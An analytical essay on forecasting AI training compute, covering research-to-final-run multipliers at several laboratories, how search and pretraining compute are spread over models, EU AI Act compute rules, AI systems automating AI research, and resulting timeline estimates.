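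A year later, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) did the same for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The final runs took 1.49 million of the 8.34 million GPU-hours, so M was 5.6. The paper compares its 82% for development with "~50%" of total compute in the earlier study, but the earlier figure should be lower. Development in the 2025 study used about half as much energy as the final runs, which is a third of total energy. Measured in GPU-hours, development was 41% of the total. Development's share therefore rose more between the two studies than the later paper reports.

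It attributes the rise to modern models going through more stages, each with its own settings to tune. The breakdown partly supports this. Reinforcement learning took about 12 times as many GPU-hours in total as in its final runs, and the stage that tests mixtures of training data took 40 times as many. Final runs at these stages are small, so a few dozen trials can use more compute than they do. But pretraining alone had a multiplier of 3.2, about twice that of the whole pipeline a year earlier, so the laboratory was also experimenting more within pretraining, the oldest stage.

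These figures leave out synthetic data, which the laboratory generated using another 4.9 million GPU-hours on a government supercomputer with less powerful chips. The hours are not comparable, but using energy as a rough common measure, M is about 5.3 without the synthetic data and 6.3 with it.

### The multipliers side by side

The table adds an estimate from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, in which Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) assumed with 90% confidence that total development compute was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. They based the range on evidence about GPT-3, two open models of similar size, and Meta's computing infrastructure. They used it as an input to their cost model and did not measure it for the four models they applied it to.

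| Models or company | Unit | Multiplier (M) | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, 2020–2023 | Compute (assumed) | 2.2 (1.2 to 4) | 46% (25% to 83%) |
| Olmo models up to 13 billion parameters | Energy | 1.5 | 67% |
| The same Olmo models | GPU-hours | 1.7 | 59% |
| Olmo 3 | GPU-hours | 5.6 | 18% |
| Olmo 3, with synthetic data | Energy | 6.3 | 16% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Dollars | 10.4 | 9.6% |
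| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | Dollars | 4.4 | 22.6% |
| MiniMax, without its video models | Dollars | 8.2 (4.3 to 15.6) | 12.2% (6.4% to 23.5%) |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | Dollars | 8.1 | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | – | Unknown | Unknown |

The estimates differ in large part because they cover different work. A company's R&D total covers everything its researchers did that year, including projects unrelated to the models it released, while the Olmo figures cover only the work on one family of models.

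Timing has a similar effect. When a company's budget is growing quickly, much of this year's research is for models that will come out later, so comparing this year's research spending with this year's models makes M too high. Denain and Wu matched spending with the models released one quarter afterwards. If the typical delay is longer, they should have used earlier, smaller research budgets, which would lower M.

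M is smaller in FLOP than in dollars, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a final run does, through waiting, debugging and crashes, so a dollar of research buys fewer operations. Morrison and colleagues cite this point but conclude the opposite, that the gap between research and final runs would widen in FLOP. If OpenAI's research chips achieved half the utilization of its final runs, its M of 10.4 in dollars would be 1 + 9.4/2, or 5.7, in FLOP. Final runs can also leave chips idle. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the chips that updated the model sat idle about 75% of the time while others generated the model's attempts at the tasks.

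Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle whether a laboratory's position in the field affects M. A follower might have a lower M because it can learn from publications, rumours and the leader's models, while the leader has to find out which ideas work at scale. MiniMax fits this account, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai doesn't fit, since its ratio is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's ratio also moves close to OpenAI's once the video models are left out.

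These figures help somewhat in judging the guesses about human tuning. Cottier and colleagues assumed that research takes 0.2 to 3 times as much compute as the final run, so Pope could be right that tuning GPT-4 took no more compute than its final run. OpenAI's research in 2024 used about nine times as much compute as all its final runs together, which is close to the low end of Byrnes's guess of 10 to 100 full-sized runs. But none of these multipliers includes research from other laboratories or earlier years, which every developer uses without having to repeat it.

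### From a project's budget to its final run

*Transformative AI and Compute*, a review of Cotra's model on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that her spending trend covers only the final training run. A forecaster who starts from a company's whole compute budget must therefore first multiply it by the final run's share.

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. In 2024, about 26% of its compute spending went to serving users, and 9.6% of the rest went to final training runs. If those proportions still held, the final runs of all its released models would cost about $3.5 billion in total. Treating the full $50 billion as the budget for one run would overstate the compute that run could use by more than a factor of ten.

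Cottier and colleagues also estimated staff costs for the four models in their study. Staff pay, including equity, made up 29% to 49% of development costs, while hardware made up 47% to 64% and energy 2% to 6%. The staff share is rough, because they inferred it from lists of contributors and assumed for most models that a typical contributor spent about a fifth of their time on the project. With compute at the remaining 51% to 71% and M at 2.2, the final run accounted for about 23% to 32% of the project's total cost.

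These amortized hardware costs include only the value the chips lose while a run uses them. Cottier and colleagues put GPT-4's final run at $40 million this way, although the chips and the equipment around them cost about $800 million to buy. The buyer pays the larger sum up front but can also use the machines for research before and after the run.

Cotra's ceiling of 1% of GDP already allows for research. She reasoned from the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme that a government might devote 1% of GDP a year to a project for five years, which adds up to 5% of one year's GDP. She then assumed that the whole project would cost five times as much as its final run, leaving 1% for the run. Dividing that 1% by a measured multiplier would therefore subtract the research twice. The right correction is to replace her factor of five:

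| Whole project's cost, relative to its final run | Ceiling for the final run, as a share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | 2.3% |
| 5 (Cotra) | 1% |
| 10.4 | 0.5% |
| 17 (M of 10.4, with compute at 60% of all costs) | 0.3% |

The highest ceiling is eight times the lowest, so the choice of ceiling changes the forecast date much less than the choice of anchor does.

Cotra believed that whole projects in 2020 cost 10 to 100 times as much as their final training runs. She expected this ratio to fall to between 2 and 10 as runs grew more expensive and waste became harder to justify. The measurements don't yet show larger budgets lowering the ratio. OpenAI, the biggest spender in the table, has the highest ratio, and Olmo's rose as its models grew. However, OpenAI's ratio of 10.4, which excludes staff costs, is close to the top of the 2 to 10 range Cotra expected.

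The measured shares all describe how companies chose to use their chips, but a forecast of what they could train depends on how much compute they could put into one run. The run a hundred times larger that Transformer described would have taken half of OpenAI's chips for three months, or an eighth of a year's compute. A company that thought one more large run would produce transformative AI could use all its chips on that run for six months, which would make the final run's share 50% of the year's compute.

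## Spreading research and pretraining compute over many models

In 2024, OpenAI used about nine times as much compute on research as on its final training runs. The compute attributed to one model is C = S/n + T, where S is research compute, n is the number of models that benefit from it, and T is the model's own training compute. A forecaster estimating the average compute per model should use a much larger n than one estimating when the first transformative model will arrive.

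### When a search pays for itself

Suppose a training run takes T, and a search that uses S finds a design that cuts every later run by a fraction s. Without the search, n runs take nT. With it, they take S + n(1 − s)T. The two totals are equal when

n = S/(sT)

If the search uses ten times as much compute as one run and saves 20% of the compute on each later run, it breaks even after 10/0.2 = 50 runs. The average compute per model, including the search, is then T. It is 1.8T after ten runs and 0.9T after a hundred, and it always stays above 0.8T.

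Real runs vary in size. If each run is five times as large as the last, the yearly growth Epoch AI reports for leading language models, the savings cover the compute used in the search after the fourth run. The first three runs save 0.2 × (1 + 5 + 25) = 6.2T, and the fourth saves another 25T. The size of the largest later run therefore matters more than the number of later runs to a developer deciding whether to run a search.

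A search result also goes out of date. According to *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, the best design was the Evolved Transformer in 2019 and Primer by 2021. A developer that made one run a year would have made two or three runs before replacing the first design, fewer than the four it needed. Some savings can outlast a design if the next search builds on it, but Primer's search started from the plain Transformer.

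### The dispute over the Evolved Transformer

The search for the Evolved Transformer led to an argument about n. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) estimated that the search emitted as much carbon dioxide as five cars do over their lifetimes, including fuel. Patterson and colleagues, who included the people who ran the search, replied two years later with measurements.

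| | Strubell and colleagues | Patterson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for the search | 656,347 kWh | 7,500 kWh |
| Emissions | 284 tonnes | 3.2 tonnes |
| Search relative to training one large Transformer | About 3,300 times (emissions) | About 180 times (FLOP) |

Strubell and colleagues' estimate was 88 times too high. They had assumed that every candidate was a full-sized Transformer trained on eight GPUs. The search had used a smaller network, which cut the compute per training step 2.3-fold, and an eighth as much data per step. Together these account for a factor of about 19, and Google's more efficient chips and data centre account for the rest.

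Strubell and colleagues listed nearly the correct running time in another row of their table, 32,623 hours on one of Google's TPU chips, compared with 32,633 in the reply. But Google had not published the chips' power draw, so the researchers left that row's emissions blank and used the GPU figure.

In their reply, Patterson and colleagues also objected to how people had used the number. A developer runs such a search once for each type of problem and set of possible designs, not once per model. They compared it to using a supercomputer to design a more efficient LED bulb, where nobody would count the whole simulation against every bulb. They blamed the popular press for the confusion, but the original table contributed to it by listing the search under the heading "Training one model".

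Their own example of reuse is Meena, a Google chatbot. They calculate that training it with the Evolved Transformer saved 48.5 tonnes of emissions, about fifteen times what the search emitted.

By the break-even formula, a single large training run can recover the compute used in a search. On the translation task the search targeted, the new design saved about 5.8e18 FLOP per run, so recovering the search's 2.91e21 FLOP would take about 500 runs. Meena's training took 1.12e23 FLOP, so saving less than 3% on one run of that size would have recovered the same amount.

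The 48.5-tonne saving, a third of what Meena's training would otherwise have emitted, may not be real. Primer's developers found that the Evolved Transformer needed slightly more compute than the plain Transformer on ordinary web text. If Meena's training text was more like web text than translation data, the search saved nothing, and no value of n would offset its emissions.

Strubell and colleagues also logged the compute they used to develop their own language-processing model. Over 172 days they ran 4,789 training jobs, which took 239,942 GPU-hours. Training the model once takes 120 GPU-hours. They estimated that adapting it to a new dataset takes 24 jobs, or 2,880 GPU-hours. This compute belongs in T because every new dataset requires it again. The other 237,000 GPU-hours are mostly S. The model would have to be adapted to more than 82 datasets for the search compute per dataset to fall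 below the tuning compute.

Patterson and colleagues were right about the size of the search and about dividing its compute over many models. Strubell and colleagues were more concerned with who can afford such work, and they recommended that governments fund shared computers for academic researchers. Dividing the compute by n doesn't address that concern, because somebody has to run the whole search before anyone can reuse its result.

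### One base model, many products

Developers reuse pretraining in much the same way, turning one base model into several products through fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), reasoning training, or distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs.

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are the best-documented case. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 2.788 million GPU-hours, all but 5,000 of which went into pretraining and an extension that let the model handle longer texts. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* estimates that the run used about 2.9e24 FLOP. The standard formulas it uses predict 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the reported figure.

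R1, a reasoning model with the same 671 billion parameters, came out in January 2025, a month after V3. In an article in *Nature* that September, DeepSeek's researchers put its additional training at about 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the $2 an hour they had assumed for V3. The cost assigned to each model depends on how the cost of the base model, V3, is divided between them.

| How the base is charged | V3 | R1 |
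|---|---|---|
| All of it to V3 | $5.6 million | $0.3 million |
| All of it to each model | $5.6 million | $5.9 million |
| Half to each | $2.8 million | $3.1 million |
| A tenth to each of ten models | $0.6 million | $0.9 million |

None of these figures includes DeepSeek's earlier research. The first row is the extra cost of R1 once DeepSeek had V3, and the second is what a company starting from nothing would have needed to spend. Comparing R1's $294,000 with the cost of another company's full pretraining run mixes these two kinds of cost.

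Distillation makes it harder to attribute compute to individual models. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train six smaller models, which it built on base models from Alibaba and Meta. Each therefore benefited from one company's pretraining and another's reasoning training, and the distillation itself used only a small part of the compute behind it.

A forecaster can make any base model's pretraining compute look negligible by counting enough descendants. Patterson and colleagues mention that programmers had copied the code for one family of image models, which came from an architecture search, more than 4,000 times, but many of those copies probably never led to a new training run. A better n includes only the models whose developers would otherwise have had to do the search or the pretraining themselves. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a base model would never have pretrained one, so the fine-tuned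 version shouldn't reduce the compute assigned to the others.

### How the European Union attributes compute

Regulators have had to settle a version of this question, because some legal duties depend on a model's training compute. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP must normally assess and reduce the "systemic risks" it poses. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what counts toward that total. They aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and that it can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

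A provider, the company that puts a model on the market, must count:

- all training that changes the model's parameters, including the training behind any existing weights it starts from
- the compute for generating private synthetic data, including examples it threw away

It can leave out:

- exploratory research that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans"
- failed experiments in generating synthetic data
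- synthetic data that is publicly available
- the training of a larger model from which it distilled this one

In terms of the formula, the Commission leaves out most of S and counts a reused base model's full compute toward every model built on it. This makes sense because the Commission uses compute as a rough guide to what a model can do, and a fine-tuned model keeps its base model's abilities regardless of who trained the base. Distillation fits this reasoning less well, because a small model can learn a great deal from a parent trained with far more than 1e25 FLOP, yet none of the parent's training compute counts toward the small model's total.

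The guidelines also treat whatever a provider does to its own model after the large pretraining run as part of the same model. On that reading, V3 and R1 would be one model trained with about 3e24 FLOP, well below the threshold.

A different company that modifies the model normally becomes a provider itself only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For V3, that threshold would be about 1e24 FLOP, or 930,000 GPU-hours at V3's rate. The training that turned V3 into R1 took less than a sixth of that many GPU-hours, so another company could have done it without exceeding the threshold. If the company can't find or estimate the original training compute, the threshold is a third of 1e25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 1e23 FLOP for any other model. A company that becomes a provider this way has to document only its own changes.

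These rules give forecasters a useful definition of T, but they don't measure how much compute a developer used to produce a model. The total includes the training compute of any base model, which the developer may have downloaded rather than trained, and omits research that may have used several times as much compute as the final run.

### Evolution's search per person

The compute used in evolution's search can also be divided among the people who benefited from it. Roughly 1e11 people have ever been born, so each person's share of Cotra's 1e41 FLOP estimate is about 1e30 FLOP, still a million times the 1e24 FLOP that a brain performs while growing up.

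The share would fall to 1e24 only if the number of people reached 1e17. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, that would take nearly 800 million years.

Dividing the total among people alone is a little arbitrary, since octopuses and crows also inherited some of what the search found. The search also used no compute beyond what the animals in it used to live. Each animal was finding food and reproducing, so every intermediate design had to support itself.

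An engineered search can work like this only if its intermediate results are valuable to someone. Otherwise a project must obtain all the compute before it produces anything valuable.

### Paying for the first model

Cotra asked when a project could first afford to train a transformative model. At that point, there are no later models to spread the search compute over. In the light-bulb comparison, the factory can't make its first bulb until the supercomputer has finished the design, even if the design eventually adds almost nothing to the price of each bulb.

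For the date of the first model, the condition is therefore

B ≥ (S − S₀) + T

B is the compute available to a project, and S₀ is search that was already done for earlier models and whose results the project can use. The number of future models doesn't appear.

The compute that developers have used so far gives a rough upper limit on S₀. Grok 4's final run took 5e26 FLOP. If ten developers each used ten times that on research, the total would be 5e28 FLOP. Allowing another factor of ten for other years and undisclosed runs gives 5e29.

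The table compares the average compute per model over a thousand models with the compute the first model needs. The last column assumes, as Cotra does, that the gap between budget and requirement shrinks tenfold every two and a half years.

| Search the project needs | S | T | Average over 1,000 models | First model, with S₀ = 5e29 | Extra wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 full-sized runs, the top of Byrnes's guess | 1e30 | 1e28 | 1.1e28 | 5.1e29 | 4 years |
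| Genome anchor | 7e33 | 1e25 | 7e30 | 7e33 | 7.5 years |
| Evolution anchor | 1e41 | 1e28 | 1e38 | 1e41 | 7.5 years |

Counting past search halves the requirement in the first row and makes no visible difference in the other two. If a transformative model needs an evolution-sized search, the industry has done little of that search so far.

This deduction covers only compute. Researchers may have had insights that an automated search would have needed 1e35 FLOP to find. But a forecaster who has already reduced S because human insight replaces search would count that insight twice by also including it in S₀. Cotra's trend in algorithmic progress already reflects what past research has achieved, so a forecaster who uses it would make the same error by including those achievements in S₀.

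Investors who expect a thousand profitable models to follow will pay for a much larger search than the first model could justify, so n can affect the date by raising B. But B can't rise beyond what existing chips allow, or beyond any ceiling the forecaster has set, such as Cotra's 1% of GDP. Ten companies that pooled equal budgets would also raise B tenfold, which equals two and a half years of growth on her trends.

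Developers can also pay for a search in instalments if each stage produces something they can sell. AI companies already do this with ordinary research. Sales of the current model, and money from investors who expect the next one to do well, fund experiments that improve later models. A larger search could be funded the same way only if it produced something sellable before it finished. The genome anchor implies about 21 billion simulated lives, and nobody knows whether a learner would be useful after 10 billion. If it became useful only near the end, a sponsor would have to supply nearly all of the 7e33 FLOP before earning anything.

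Pretraining that a company has already done reduces the new compute required in the same way. Once DeepSeek had V3, it needed only 5% more GPU-hours to produce its first major reasoning model. A forecaster who assumed that DeepSeek had to spend another $5.9 million would have overestimated the new spending about twentyfold. If transformative AI needs only further training on a base model that some company already sells, the compute for that base model belongs in S₀, and the first transformative model could come soon after the base model.

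## Trading researchers against experiments, and AI systems as researchers

The formula C = S/n + T has no term for human thought. When a researcher rules out an idea by reasoning alone, the laboratory saves the compute for testing it, and no other term in the formula increases. How far a laboratory can replace experiments with thinking depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another.

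### Doubling the researchers

Suppose a laboratory has some researchers and a fixed amount of compute for experiments, and the two matter equally at the start. Set both of them, and the laboratory's research output, to 1. The standard formula is

output = (½E^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

E is experiment compute and L is the number of researchers, and both start at 1. Doubling L while holding E fixed raises output to 1.47 if the two are good substitutes (σ = 2.58), and to 1.33 if they are poor substitutes (σ = 0.5). In the first case, ρ is about 0.61 and L^ρ is 1.53, and output is the average of 1.53 and 1, raised to the power 1/0.61. In the second, ρ is −1 and L^ρ is 0.5, so the average is 0.75 and output is 1/0.75.

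| σ | Output with 2 times the researchers | With 100 times | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 35 | No limit |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first three rows give similar results when the number of researchers doubles, but different results when it grows a hundredfold. When σ is below 1, extra researchers can eventually only wait for experiments, so output reaches a ceiling. This ceiling matters little to a laboratory that is hiring people, but it matters a lot to one that could run a hundred AI systems for every person.

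### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A laboratory that keeps its costs down will use more compute per researcher as compute gets cheaper relative to wages, and σ is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. The estimate uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

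When they measured research compute in FLOP, σ was 2.58, so compute and researchers looked like good substitutes. When they instead measured it as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models (research compute divided by training compute), σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that compute and researchers can't substitute for each other at all.

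The answers differ because models grew so fast. A FLOP became much cheaper relative to a researcher's time, and companies bought far more FLOP per researcher. But a near-full-sized experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's time, and companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as we would expect if researchers need them to make progress.

The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. The exact ratio doesn't affect σ, but a change in it over time would, and the Allen Institute's ratio rose sharply between two generations of models. The assumption also makes the number of near-full-sized experiments constant, and Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate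 could be badly wrong for this reason. Their first estimate is also uncertain, because it fell to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1, when they calculated compute prices differently, although they describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar.

They do give one reason to prefer the experiment-based version. If FLOP were the right measure, adding the size of the company's models to the regression shouldn't have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely.

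### Gains that appear only at scale

Researchers can save compute by running smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size were just as informative, the same compute would allow a thousand times as many experiments. This works less well for improvements whose benefits appear only in large models.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for such improvements by training three kinds of language model at a range of sizes: a modern Transformer, a "retro" Transformer without the main changes made since 2017, and an LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) infer from these results that algorithmic progress in pretraining has been about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models.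 Over five years, that compounds to about 8-fold for a small model and 100-fold for a large one.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson et al., 2025) sorts individual inventions in a similar way. It classes the Transformer and mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token) as compute-dependent. It classes several others as compute-independent, including layer normalization (rescaling the numbers that pass between layers), rotary embeddings (a way of marking each token's position) and FlashAttention (a faster routine for the Transformer's central calculation). These three help even when compute is very scarce, and the paper credits compute-independent inventions with a large part of the progress in language models.

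Thinking should therefore save more compute on some problems than on others. A researcher can test a faster attention routine on a few chips, but may drop an idea that helps only in very large models because a small test shows almost no benefit. Gains that grow with scale can still show up in small tests, though. Researchers discovered the Transformer with a tiny fraction of the compute that companies now use to train one.

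Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may have found algorithms suited to large models because they were building large models. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look instead for improvements that work at a fixed size. Alternatively, many gains may be unusable without more compute, in which case better algorithms would soon stop producing better models unless training runs also grew.

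### Forecasting models with a research sector

In Cotra's forecast, algorithms improve on a fixed schedule, regardless of who does the research. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model kept her method of estimating training compute but added a research process that AI speeds up. The model divides AI research into many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as training compute grows. The share of tasks automated, the compute for running AI workers and the compute for experiments together determine how fast software improves. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports that models of this kind, including Davidson's, set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67. At these values, the tasks that AI can't yet do limit the pace of research, however much AI speeds up the others.

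The December 2025 model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, separates coding from "research taste", the judgement to pick experiments worth running. Experiment compute limits the gains from more coding labour, while better taste gets more out of the same compute. One parameter, equivalent to the last column of the table above, sets how fast research would go with unlimited coding labour. Its 90% interval runs from 2 to 201.

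AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model did, largely because the group now expects AI to speed up research less before then. The model has 33 parameters. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, uses eight parameters and gives late 2032 as the median date for automating more than 99% of AI research. Because so little is known about the ceiling on coding labour, the extra 25 parameters may not make a forecast more accurate.

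### AI systems on the research staff

By 2026 the leading laboratories were using AI systems for much of this work, so the thinking itself had begun to use compute. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August OpenAI's research organization was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000 a day.

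These figures measure how much researchers use the systems, and OpenAI cautions that research as a whole probably isn't speeding up in proportion. People still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI also says compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease. In August, new security rules restricted work on Astra, the company's newest model, and the GPUs assigned to Astra-class work fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved about 85% of the freed compute to work on other models, which suggests that they had more experiments in mind than they had the chips to run.

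Anthropic measures automation by the share of research work that its model Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put that share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising the work. Tadepalli explains that the index divides the company's model research into 378 task categories, weights them by staff time and rates how far each is automated. Anthropic rated the tasks with its own models and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks Claude leads.

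If the 26% share of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Help with the other 74% would increase this speedup, and delays in checking Claude's work would reduce it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become Anthropic's constraint. By August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic judged its research to be significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast.

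### Whether the research pays for itself

Better AI systems help produce better AI systems, so forecasters need to know whether this loop can keep accelerating without more chips or people. Cunningham and colleagues estimate what that would require, measuring ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks.

Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so each doubling of efficiency has taken about a doubling of research effort. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

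The evidence falls short of that. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when coding agents were new and had no clear benefit. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, and reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is too high. If the true gain is less than twofold, as Anthropic's own assessment implies, the return is at most about 4% per point. They also think the return has been rising, so the loop could still become self-sustaining.

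In October 2026, Tadepalli reached a less negative result. In his model, AI has to improve in two ways. It has to take over more kinds of research task, or the remaining human tasks will limit progress. It also has to do more work per unit of compute, or a fixed number of chips will be spread too thinly as it takes on more tasks. Both happened fast enough in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against treating this as a probability.

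His central estimate for work per unit of compute is 1.07, where anything above 1 is enough. He divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff, which grew about 2.4-fold a year. Using Cunningham and colleagues' assumption that research inputs triple every year would have given 0.84, so a fairly small disagreement about inputs can move the estimate below 1.

Tadepalli also leaves out the compute for experiments. His elasticity of 0.61 measures how well AI can substitute for people across tasks, not how well thinking can substitute for experiments. If near-full-sized experiments are as hard to replace as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests, the loop could stall even when both of his conditions hold.

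### What to add to S

Search compute now has two parts:

S = E + A

E is the compute for experiments and A is the compute for running AI systems that do research. Running a finished model doesn't normally count towards C, but running it to design its successor does. That compute belongs in S because later models can reuse the results.

Some estimates of S already include A. OpenAI reports its internal coding inference as a share of research compute, so a multiplier based on its total research compute in 2026 would already count the compute used by AI researchers. The 2024 multiplier of 10.4 dates from before AI researchers were widely used, so a forecaster who starts from it would need to add A separately.

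To estimate how much compute a future AI workforce would use, a forecaster can start from Cotra's figure of 1e16 FLOP per subjective second for a transformative model. One such system, running continuously at human speed, would use about 3e23 FLOP a year. Ten thousand would use 3e27, a third of the median for a final training run under her lifetime anchor. A million would use as much compute each year as thirty such runs. Whether that much thinking was useful would depend on σ.

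The share of research compute that today's laboratories use to run AI researchers is unknown. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported in July that the share used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but it gave no starting level. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. Suppose experiments use nine times as much compute as the final run, as all of OpenAI's research did in 2024.

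| AI researchers' share of research compute | A, in final runs | S, in final runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 9.1 |
| 10% | 1 | 10 |
| 50% | 9 | 18 |

Over this range, the uncertainty in S is at most a factor of two, much smaller than the gaps between Cotra's anchors. The figure matters more for the feedback loop. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, each additional point of ability boosts research by the share of all research spending, including salaries, that goes to running AI systems, multiplied by a factor they estimate at 0.15 to 0.3. To reach the 15% threshold, running AI systems would have to take up about half of all research spending with the higher factor, and essentially all of it with the lower. The factor comes from 2023 research and may be out of date, and their entry for the share is "No data available."

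## Turning the split into a date

To turn an estimate of search and training compute into a date, a forecaster needs to know how fast available compute grows. The usual measure is effective compute, which Open Philanthropy's account of Davidson's takeoff model defines as physical compute multiplied by software progress. In its example, one FLOP with 2025 software may do the work of ten FLOP with 2020 software.

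Suppose effective compute grows by a factor of g each year. If the largest training run today uses B FLOP and a transformative model needs R, the wait in years is

t = log(R/B) / log(g)

Each extra order of magnitude in R adds the same number of years, whatever the starting point.

### Years per order of magnitude

In a 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten reports that she and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but that it grew 10.7-fold. The higher figure comes from John Crox, who in 2025 compared Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data. It combines 3.6-fold growth in physical compute with a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency. Physical compute grew because companies spent more, chips became cheaper and training runs became longer. Cotra and Davidson had left out the length of runs.

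The 3.6 rate looks high for the original forecasts, because Cotra's three trends multiply to about 2.5 a year and Crox gives the same figure for Davidson's model. The table therefore includes all three rates.

| Added to the requirement | Orders of magnitude | Delay at 2.5 times a year | At 3.6 times | At 10.7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research, at ten times the final run | 1 | 2.5 years | 1.8 years | 1 year |
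| From the lifetime anchor to the genome anchor | 5.5 | 14 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| From the lifetime anchor to the evolution anchor | 13 | 33 years | 23 years | 13 years |

Including all of evolution's search in the compute requirement delays the date by more than a decade, even at the fastest rate. Including laboratory research delays it by a year or two, but often the right delay is zero. The trend in the size of the largest runs already excludes research, because companies' experiments use compute beyond those runs. If research takes nine units of compute for every unit of final training, both the full requirement and the full budget are ten times larger, and the factor cancels. The delay in the first row applies only when a forecaster compares a requirement that includes research with a budget that doesn't, or when a project has to do ten times more research per run than laboratories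 do now.

### A forecast from start to finish

The forecast starts from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP in July 2025 and first converts it into the equivalent FLOP with 2020 methods, the terms in which Cotra stated her requirements. At her rate of 1.3-fold algorithmic progress a year, the equivalent is about 2e27 FLOP. At a threefold rate, five years of progress multiplies the physical figure by 243, to 1.2e29 FLOP.

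The second step is to find the gap to each anchor. The genome anchor's median is 3e33 FLOP, 4.4 orders of magnitude above 1.2e29. At 10.7-fold annual growth, each order of magnitude takes 0.97 years, so the largest run would reach the genome median after 4.3 years, in late 2029. The same steps give the other dates. The last column assumes that growth slows sharply at the end of 2028, for reasons given below.

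| Anchor | Median requirement, 2020 methods | 3.6 times a year | 10.7 times a year | 10.7 times, slowing after 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 2026 | 2024 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 1e31 | 2032 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Genome | 3e33 | 2036 | 2029 | 2031 |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 | 2038 | 2030 | 2035 |
| Long horizon | 1e38 | 2044 | 2034 | 2047 |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 2050 | 2037 | 2057 |

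Each date is the year in which the largest run would have a 50% chance of being big enough, if that anchor were correct. It doesn't account for whether researchers would know how to use the compute.

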